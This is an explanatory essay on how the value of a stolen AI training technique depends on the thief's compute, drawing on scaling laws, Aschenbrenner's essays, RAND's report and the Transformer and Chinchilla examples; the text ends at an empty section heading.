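# Does a stolen AI training technique help a rival with little computing power?

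## How the value of a training technique can depend on compute

Developers train an AI model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. How good the model becomes depends mainly on the data, the techniques and the compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. A technique is any method that improves training, such as a new layout for the network or a better way of choosing data. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

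Leading AI companies used to publish most of their training techniques but now keep many of them secret. If a rival company or country with few chips stole one, how much it helped would depend on how the technique's benefit changes with the size of the training run. Some techniques could help make up for the missing chips, while others, developed for enormous runs, would be of little use to a rival that can't do one.

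Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest known training run in mid-2026 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable at any given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute has roughly what the leaders had seventeen months earlier.

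Developers follow the progress of training through the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Loss falls with compute along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast the removable part of the loss falls as compute rises. Halving the removable loss through compute alone takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, which is a large multiple because a is small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts the multiple at roughly 90 for Chinchilla, a widely used scaling law from 2022.

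### Techniques and weights

A thief inside an AI company could take the weights of a finished model or the techniques that produced it. These are very different, though news stories tend to conflate them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, excludes weights from its definition of an insight for this reason. Someone who has the weights has a working model, which they can run the same day and adapt to their own purposes without a training run or research of their own.

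To use a stolen training technique, a thief has to train a model with it, which takes compute, data and engineers. But the technique stays useful from one model to the next. The RAND report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no new model to deploy, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A thief without the means to use a technique can sell it to someone who has them.

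Techniques are also harder to guard than weights. Weights sit in large files on a limited number of servers, whereas some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough to explain over the phone. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but the distinction matters here because a thief who takes only a technique must still pay for training, and the size of the run the thief can afford may determine what the theft was worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the value of any particular theft, which would require a measure of a technique's value.

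### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a technique's value is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If a technique has a gain of 3, a developer who adopts it can reach the old result with a third of the compute.

For years researchers mostly treated this gain as a single number per technique. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treated it as a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs exactly as well as the old method with compute C. It is easy to forget that C is the old method's compute, because a laboratory that has just acquired a technique will naturally start from the size of its own cluster, which it will use to run the new method. A newsletter article on software progress from Epoch AI also starts from the new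 method's compute, and defines effective compute as the gain multiplied by the compute a developer actually uses.

Comparing two scaling laws shows why a technique's gain can grow with compute. The old method has exponent a, the new method has exponent b, and N is the new method's compute. Both methods have the same irreducible loss E, because E is a property of the text.

Old method: loss − E = A × C^(−a)

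New method: loss − E = B × N^(−b)

The two models are equally good when the right-hand sides are equal. Solving for N gives

N = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

and dividing C by N gives the gain:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The sign of the last exponent determines how the gain changes with compute. If b is larger than a, so that the new method's loss falls faster, the exponent is positive and the gain grows as compute increases. If b equals a, C drops out and the gain is the same at any amount of compute. If b is smaller than a, the gain shrinks as compute increases, and in a large enough run the new method becomes worse than the old one.

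The same gain in terms of the new method's budget is

g(N) = (A/B)^(1/a) × N^(b/a − 1)

In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older type of language model, and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind today's models. At those values, the gain grows 1.9 times for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute and 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's. The figures differ because the Transformer needs only about five times more compute to match a tenfold increase for the LSTM, so a tenfold increase for the Transformer matches a more than tenfold increase for the LSTM.

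On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a gain that is the same at every level of compute shifts the whole line to the left, while a gain that grows with compute makes the line steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability, assumes for its main estimates that all progress shifts the line without changing its slope. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the slope may also have changed, and leaves testing this to later work.

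Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a single test at any size would be enough to establish a technique's value if its gain were known to be constant. A technique whose gain changes with compute needs tests at many sizes. It might double efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiply it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A rival that tests a stolen technique in a small run could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate its value.

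There is some evidence that a technique's gains can also shrink as compute grows, though this gets less attention. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering training text helps in smaller runs, but that not filtering works best when data is scarce and compute plentiful. The evidence on optimizers, the rules by which a computer adjusts the weights during training, is less settled. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that newer optimizers were up to 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one in small models, and only 1.1 times in a model with 1.2 billion weights. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) got close to 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, after adjusting the training settings correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment,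 the advantage quickly vanished. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the reported shrinkage, and a thief who gets the optimizer but not the tuning rules may well see the same shrinkage.

### A leader with 100 units and a rival with 10

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a rival has 10. Both start with the same method, so the gap is tenfold. The leader then discovers a new technique and keeps it secret, and the rival later copies it. The table shows the gap in effective compute at each stage, measured in units of the old method. Each laboratory's gain from the technique is the gain it gets with its own amount of compute.

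| Technique | Gain for the leader | Gain for the rival | Gap before the technique | Gap when only the leader has it | Gap after the rival copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing gain | 50 | 20 | 10 | 500 | 25 |
| Constant gain | 3 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Shrinking gain | 1.2 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose the technique's gain grows with compute, so that it multiplies the leader's 100 units by 50 but would multiply the rival's 10 units by only 20. While only the leader has the technique, it has 5,000 units of effective compute, 500 times the rival's 10. Once the rival has it too, the rival's 10 units count as 200, and the leader's advantage falls to 25 times. These numbers are invented, but the gain grows 2.5 times over a tenfold increase in compute, close to the 2.4 times that follows from the measured exponents.

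Copying any of the three techniques narrows the gap by a factor equal to the rival's own gain, so any technique that works at all at the rival's scale is worth having. The techniques differ in how the final gap compares with the gap before the discovery. If the gain is the same at every scale, copying returns the gap to its original size. If the gain shrinks as compute increases, the rival ends up closer to the leader than it was before the discovery. If the gain grows with compute, copying reverses most of the widening that the discovery caused, but the gap remains two and a half times as wide as it was before.

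A leader still has good reason to protect techniques that favour large runs. In this example, leaking the technique whose gain grows with compute does by far the most damage, cutting the lead from 500 to 25.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme case in which the leader would not need to worry about theft. In its model, better techniques raise capability in proportion, but only while training compute is large enough to make use of them. At a fixed amount of compute T, capability stops rising at T². A rival with 10 units could then never get past a capability of 100, however many secrets it stole, while the leader, with 100 units, could reach 10,000. The model marks one end of the range of possibilities, and nobody has shown that real techniques behave this way. The paper's appendix also gives a reason for caution about extrapolating from the past. Developers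 may have found techniques that suit large runs because they were scaling up at the time. A developer facing a long shortage of compute might look for and find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the leader may not have the techniques that a compute-poor rival would most want.

### The same gap in other units

The figure of 25 depends on the unit used to measure compute. After the theft, both laboratories use the new method, one with 100 units of compute and the other with 10, so the gap is tenfold again when counted in the new method's own compute. The choice of unit does not change the models.

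Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate of efficiency gain for one series of models depended on what they compared it with. The series consisted of steadily larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word. Its efficiency grew about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it had only a one-time twofold gain over ordinary Transformers, with no growth after that.

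The gap is ten both at the start and after the theft, but the first ten is counted in the old method's compute and the second in the new method's. If the gain follows the same power law at every size, the gaps for the growing technique, all counted in the new method's compute, are about 5 at the start, 85 before the theft and 10 after it. So even after the theft, the gap is roughly twice what it was at the start. Either unit works for a comparison over time, as long as it stays the same throughout.

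It is safer to give the result as capability as well. If the removable loss is set to 1 for one unit of compute under the old method, the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 puts the rival at 0.86 and the leader at 0.73. The discovery lowers the leader's loss to 0.57, and the theft lowers the rival's to 0.70. The difference in loss therefore goes from 0.12 to 0.29 and back down to 0.14, which is much less dramatic than the change in the ratios from 10 to 500 to 25. The rival also ends up slightly ahead of where the leader was before the discovery, which the ratio of 25 doesn't show.

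Using loss to measure performance is also a choice, and Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the answer. They compare a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and shared techniques. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap between the two always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap normally closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

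Whether a larger model keeps its advantage can depend on which of two very similar measures is used. One programmer might check an AI agent's work every few hours and want it to be free of mistakes. Success rates cannot exceed 100 percent, so a smaller model will eventually be good enough. Another programmer might want to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure. In a simple mathematical model where every step has to succeed, that length doubles each time the error rate per step is halved, and it has no upper limit, so the larger model keeps its advantage indefinitely. Chess against human opponents resembles the first case, because a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and a supercomputer could do no more than that.

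### Reaching a capability and staying ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how cheaper training affects developers with very different budgets. In the model, hardware prices determine how much compute a developer can buy with a given budget, and training techniques determine how much performance that compute yields. When hardware gets cheaper or techniques improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) builds on the same tendency, in which falling costs give more actors reason to acquire a capability that someone else has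 already demonstrated.

The improvement also increases the performance that any budget can buy, including the largest, which is called the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an unnamed "Capability X". A large investor reaches it first, a middling company some time later and an individual last. By then the large investor has moved on to things the other two cannot do. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe the time between the leader reaching a capability and everyone else reaching it as a critical period, in which governments and companies can prepare defences. Stealing a technique can shorten this period.

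The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once, which its makers know is unrealistic. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The model's makers expect secret techniques to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and people changing jobs. While a technique is secret, only its owner benefits from the performance effect. A theft brings the world closer to the model's assumption by giving the thief the access effect that secrecy had held back. The size of that effect depends on how the technique's gain changes with compute. The model doesn't establish this relationship, because the slopes of its curves are only illustrative.

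Asking whether a stolen technique "helps" a rival therefore runs together three questions.

1. Does the rival gain at all? It does if the technique's gain at the rival's own budget is above 1. That is true of all three techniques in the example, but it is not guaranteed. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of techniques that make small models worse and large ones better.
2. Does the rival catch up? In effective compute, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget draws level only if the gain at its own scale is ten times the leader's. Nothing in the example comes near that. On measures with an upper limit the rival can still catch up eventually, and Fogelson and colleagues find that techniques with growing gains do not change this. They add that the gap may widen first, and that closing it may take a long time.
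3. Does the rival cross a fixed capability threshold? This depends on the rival's own effective compute and not at all on the leader's.

The technique that leaves the rival furthest behind the leader can also be the only one that gives the rival a dangerous capability. After copying, the rival has 200 units of effective compute with the growing gain, 30 with the constant gain and 20 with the shrinking gain. Suppose the capability takes 150 units, more than the 100 the leader had before the discovery. The growing gain takes both laboratories past that threshold, the constant gain takes only the leader past it, and the shrinking gain takes neither. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the growing gain had multiplied the rival's compute by 2 instead of 20, the rival would have had only 20 units.

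Which of these questions matters most depends on what the model will be used for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the harm is possible once the model is good enough, and someone else having a better one does little to reduce it. In automated trading, by contrast, profit goes to whoever is slightly faster, so a rival that has improved twentyfold but is still behind may earn nothing from the improvement.

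## The claim that stolen techniques matter more than a larger cluster

The best-known argument that stolen techniques would matter a great deal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, he wrote that within a few years the techniques American laboratories were then developing would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. (A cluster is the set of linked chips on which a model trains.) He considered this much more important than the American export controls on chips, and predicted that the laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

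The claim is that everything worth stealing adds up to a compute-equivalent gain of between 10 and 100. Aschenbrenner was not writing about a rival with few chips, and such a rival might not get the same gain.

### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

Aschenbrenner bases his numbers on *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an earlier essay in the series. There he estimates that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. Over the four years after GPT-4, that compounds to about 100-fold, with a range from 10 to 1,000. His evidence is a nine-year trend in image classifiers, an Epoch AI estimate for language models, and prices. For example, GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 did at its launch, despite being far more capable.

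The argument depends on secrecy as well as the rate of progress, because if every laboratory published its advances, they would all improve together and there would be nothing to steal. Aschenbrenner observed that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected the American ones to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. At his rate, two years of unshared progress are worth a factor of 10 and four years a factor of 100. Methods that get more out of a model after its main training, such as having it reason step by step, add to this.

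He thought export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, and that one year of leaked techniques would cancel that increase.

The claim also rests on Aschenbrenner's fear that laboratories would soon run out of internet text to train on, after which more compute would no longer produce a better model. A larger cluster could not then replace a technique for getting past this "data wall". This is the strongest part of the argument when applied to a leader or a rival of similar size. It is weaker for a rival with a tenth of the compute, which would reach the wall later because smaller training runs use less text.

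In these essays, the thief's shortage of chips is temporary. *The Free World Must Prevail* describes China's path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Aschenbrenner expected electric power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and pointed out that in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. A thief with as much compute as the leader needs only the techniques to catch up.

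### How RAND defines and values an insight

RAND's report on securing algorithmic insights, written two years later, is much more cautious in tone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance its efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition includes both ideas and their working implementations, and covers methods for running a finished model as well as for training one.

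They call insights compact because many can be explained in a phone call, although an end-to-end training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal, so a company can't count on its best ideas being too large to steal.

RAND calls an insight transferable if it works across different model families, hardware, tasks or kinds of data. This definition leaves out transfer between training runs of different sizes, which matters most for a rival with few chips. An insight could meet all of RAND's criteria and still do little in a small run.

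According to the report, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude from this that stealing insights could save an adversary years of work and help it make up for a lack of hardware.

The second chapter notes that the adversary would still need enough hardware, but it gives no number. An appendix of examples gives no compute requirements either, though these must vary a lot, since the examples range from the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs to methods designed to save memory, such as fine-tuning a model whose weights are stored at low precision. The report also singles out techniques applied after the main training, because a small team could use them to improve a model that anyone can download. These may well be the best techniques to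 steal for a thief without a large cluster.

In one of the report's scenarios, a fictional company has a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. That value depends on the size of the company's training budget. If a recipe halves the cost of training, a company with a $1 billion budget saves $500 million and a company with a $100 million budget saves $50 million, even though the gain is twofold for both.

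### Where the eight months come from

RAND's figure and Aschenbrenner's language-model estimate have the same origin, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence. Both come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The team collected published results for more than 400 language models, of which 231 came with enough detail to use, and looked at how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then fitted a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its date:

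loss = A × P^(−p) × e^(−rt) + B × D^(−d) × e^(−st)

P is the number of weights, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The exponents p and d set how fast loss falls as the model and its data grow, while r and s set how fast it falls over time when both are held fixed. A and B are constants. The formula omits the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely.

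A year of progress shrinks the data term by a factor of e^s, as much as multiplying the data by e^(s/d) would. It also shrinks the weights term as much as multiplying the number of weights by e^(r/p) would. Compute is roughly proportional to weights times data, so adding s/d and r/p gives the yearly growth rate of effective compute.

Extrapolating this rate of progress from 2014 to 2023 gives the often-quoted figure of 22,000, meaning that better techniques would have improved performance over those nine years as much as 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say they never observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. The uncertainty is also large, with a 90 percent interval for the halving time of 2 to 22 months in the published version.

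The paper also does not quite support Aschenbrenner's view that techniques contribute at least half of AI progress. It attributes 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent to techniques, though it leaves out everything done after the main training.

The main problem with applying the formula to a rival with little compute is its assumption that a year of progress is worth the same factor in a run on a single chip as in the largest run in the world. Its calendar terms multiply the loss by the same amount whatever the values of P and D. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these fitted the data about as well as their preferred version. The data therefore don't show whether the gains were constant or grew with compute.

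They acknowledged that recent techniques might bring little or no benefit in runs much smaller than today's, and that the study offers no compelling evidence that someone could use them to make a very small model match a much larger one. That caution applies directly to a thief with little computing power, but it does not appear in RAND's summary of the figure. Gundlach and colleagues later found that most of the gains they could measure depended on scale.

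### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good techniques in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is hard to believe and could badly distort the estimate.

Suppose a laboratory with unusually good techniques decides it can beat its competitors with a modest amount of data, and its model does well. Data will seem hardly to matter, because the records don't show the better techniques. The fitted value of d will then be too low, and the estimated rate of progress, which is s divided by d, will be too high.

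Some evidence supports this. In controlled experiments that held the technique fixed and varied only the amount of data, d was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If the data term falls by 3 percent in a year, matching that fall would take more than twice as much data with an exponent of 0.04, but only about 9 percent more with 0.37. On this basis, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the study overstates progress by a factor of about nine.

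Whitfill heavily qualifies that number. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way. If the companies with the most data also have the best techniques, the formula attributes the effects of both to data and underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the formula estimated a true rate of 45 percent a year as 93 percent when companies with better techniques had less data, and as 16.5 percent when they had more.

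In the Epoch AI newsletter article on software progress, Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called the objection potentially devastating. He still believes that progress is fast, and his best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That estimate includes methods applied after the main training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

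The table shows how long a tenfold or hundredfold gain would take to build up at these rates. It applies Whitfill's ninefold correction to the whole rate, though that correction was for data alone.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to a gain of 10 | Time to a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 3.2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
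| The same, slow end (22 months) | 1.5 | 6 years | 12 years |
| The same, fast end (2 months) | 64 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Whitfill's first-pass correction | 1.1 | 20 years | 40 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months | 13 to 20 months |

I would not put much weight on any single row.

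The faster estimates also include gains that don't require stealing a technique, such as those from better data and from distillation, which a rival can do through a public interface.

Even a better estimate of the yearly rate of progress would not show how much a theft is worth. The rate measures how far the whole field moved, but the value of a theft is the difference between what two laboratories know in the same year. Ho and colleagues set that difference to zero in their formula, and Whitfill treats it as an unobserved error term. Estimating one company's lead over another from the yearly rate therefore requires a guess about secrecy.

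### What thieves are known to have taken

The 12 to 24 months in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in mid-2026. Few thefts are publicly documented, and two of the three best-known cases began before he made the forecast.

The closest case to what he feared happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported the following year that an intruder had entered an internal forum and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. No public evidence shows that a rival used the stolen details.

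Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took mostly designs for chips and for the systems that link them. These designs are most useful to someone building a very large cluster, and the case did not establish that any rival used them to train a better model.

The third case is the 2026 breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to write and check training material for AI companies. The worry was that the attackers had obtained details of how Mercor's customers train their models. If so, they took data and data methods more than model designs, and again no rival is known to have benefited.

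This silence is only weak evidence that the thefts didn't help. A company that benefits from a stolen technique has good reason to hide it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training tricks leave no visible trace in the finished model. Still, the claim that secrets are worth a cluster ten times larger rests on extrapolated trends, and no documented theft supports it.

### What a thief with a tenth of the compute would need

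Suppose the claim is right and the secrets multiply effective compute by 10 at every scale. Stealing all of them would then help a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute as much as a tenfold larger cluster would. But the leader gets the same gain from them, so the rival stays tenfold behind. Aschenbrenner's conclusion that China could match American capabilities therefore depends on China also building the clusters, as it does in his scenario.

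Even the more modest claim, that the theft is worth a tenfold larger cluster to this rival, requires the secrets to build up to a tenfold gain before others find them independently. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, that takes more than two years, which is a long time for an idea to stay inside one company. RAND's report notes that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. Reasoning models fit Aschenbrenner's description of the coming breakthrough quite well, and DeepSeek published a method for training them within months of OpenAI's first one.

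The claim also requires the gain to hold in a smaller training run. If the gain grows 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in compute, as the exponents measured for the LSTM and the Transformer imply, secrets that give the leader a tenfold gain would give a rival with a tenth of its compute about a fourfold gain, and one with a hundredth less than a twofold gain. A fourfold gain is well short of the claim, though it would still more than offset the threefold cost increase that Aschenbrenner attributed to export controls.

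The benefit also depends on how many of the techniques the thief gets. A tenfold gain probably comes from several techniques whose effects multiply. If four of them contribute a factor of 1.8 each, a thief who obtains two gets a gain of about 3. This is why RAND recommends dividing research into compartments, so that one breach exposes only part of it. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any given breakthrough, which makes the full set harder to collect than a single idea overheard in conversation.

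The claim looks most plausible for a rival with little computing power when the stolen technique needs no large training run. A method for improving a finished model could greatly help a laboratory that starts from a free, downloadable model, even if it could not have trained that model itself.

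## The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction: gains that grow with compute

The two best-documented techniques that pay off mainly in large training runs are the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide a training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. The correction is named after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test it. Gundlach and colleagues credit the two techniques with most of the progress they could measure in language models. Both are now public, but they allow a fairly concrete estimate of what a rival with few chips would have gained by getting them early.

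### How an LSTM and a Transformer read text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LSTM takes in one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token, calculations called gates set how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to use in predicting what comes next. When the LSTM reaches the thousandth token, it has only the information about the earlier text that remains in memory after 999 updates.

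A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. For each token, it computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what would be useful to know at that point, and compares it with a key computed for every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's information is used in the prediction. This operation, called attention, can connect a pronoun on the third page to a name on the first in one step.

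Doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons attention makes, while an LSTM's work only doubles. But the Transformer makes better use of long passages. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both designs on the same text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later ones. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes Transformers' faster improvement with size to this use of long contexts. It also notes that techniques with a constant gain are more common than techniques that improve the exponent.

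The Transformer also saves training time in a way that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Because the whole passage is available during training, a Transformer can process all its tokens at once, and AI chips are good at parallel work. An LSTM has to process the tokens one after another. A laboratory with few chips would also get this time saving.

### The scaling experiments

To measure how the gain changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of small models on the same collection of web text. The LSTMs had between 1.6 million and about 20 million weights, and the modern Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million. The third family, which they call the Retro Transformer, had four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. For each design, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) at eleven model sizes, then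 fitted a curve to choose the rate for the remaining sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

They then took the lowest loss each family reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and plotted the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. A scaling law is a straight line on such a graph, and its slope is the scaling exponent. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. So nearly all of the extra steepness came from the Transformer itself rather than from later refinements.

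The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of about 4.4. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer used around 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach the first loss and 3×10¹⁶ to reach the second, so a thirtyfold increase in compute raised the gain from using the Transformer almost fourfold. Extrapolating these trends to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

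That last figure is an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of what a thief could have gained by stealing from Google in early 2017. The exponents for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer imply that a laboratory with a tenth of the leading compute would have had a gain of roughly 36.

### How to split a training budget

The Chinchilla correction is a change of plan, with no new design or code. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to change the weights afterwards. With P weights and D tokens, the compute is therefore

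C = 6 × P × D

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

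Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

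At a fixed budget, one percent more weights means about one percent less text. The best split is the point where the benefit of the first exactly offsets the harm of the second:

α × A/P^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6PD gives

P ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) = C^0.45

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)) = C^0.55

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated these exponents in two ways that do not use the formula, and got values between 0.49 and 0.51. Weights and text should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when the compute budget grows tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73 for weights and 0.27 for text.

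The error came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. They used one learning rate schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually, so that it is small by the end of a run. A run planned to stop at the point where they took the reading would have reached a lower loss, and this distorted their estimate of how much text a model needs. Many of their models were also very small. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that blames the error on this and on leaving out embedding weights, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

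Gundlach and colleagues wrote both rules as formulas, assuming the Chinchilla loss formula is correct. Putting three budgets into these formulas gives the results below.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan split | Chinchilla split | Removable loss, Kaplan | Removable loss, Chinchilla | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million weights, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million weights, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.299 | 1.296 | 1.0 |
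| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion weights, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion weights, 91 billion tokens | 0.702 | 0.639 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion weights, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | 0.427 | 0.315 | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give nearly the same model size and amount of training text. A laboratory at that scale could have stolen the correction, applied it and seen no difference. At 10²³ FLOP, the Kaplan model is far too large for the amount of text it is trained on, and too little text accounts for 0.371 of its removable loss of 0.427. The Chinchilla split reaches the same loss with about a seventh of the compute.

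Unlike the Transformer's gain, the Chinchilla correction's gain doesn't follow a single power law. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules for splitting compute between model size and training data agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP and disagree again below it, where Kaplan's rule makes models too small. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the correction gives a gain of about 1.5 times.

In practice, the whole secret is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. The splits in the table use more text than that because the fitted formula favours smaller models than the other two methods do. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, disputes the published constants and their confidence intervals, so the table shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its exact size.

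DeepMind tested the correction in one large run. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better on almost every other task. By the loss formula, the gain was about 3.8. That is much less than the 14 the formula would give for a model whose compute was split strictly by Kaplan's rule, because Gopher's developers had already used more than twice as much text as that rule prescribes. The correction's actual gain was probably smaller than the comparison between the two rules implies.

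Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less computing power to run. A laboratory short of chips needs that saving every time someone uses the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on 20 tokens per weight is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that, accepting a less efficient training run to get a model that takes less computing power to use.

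### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

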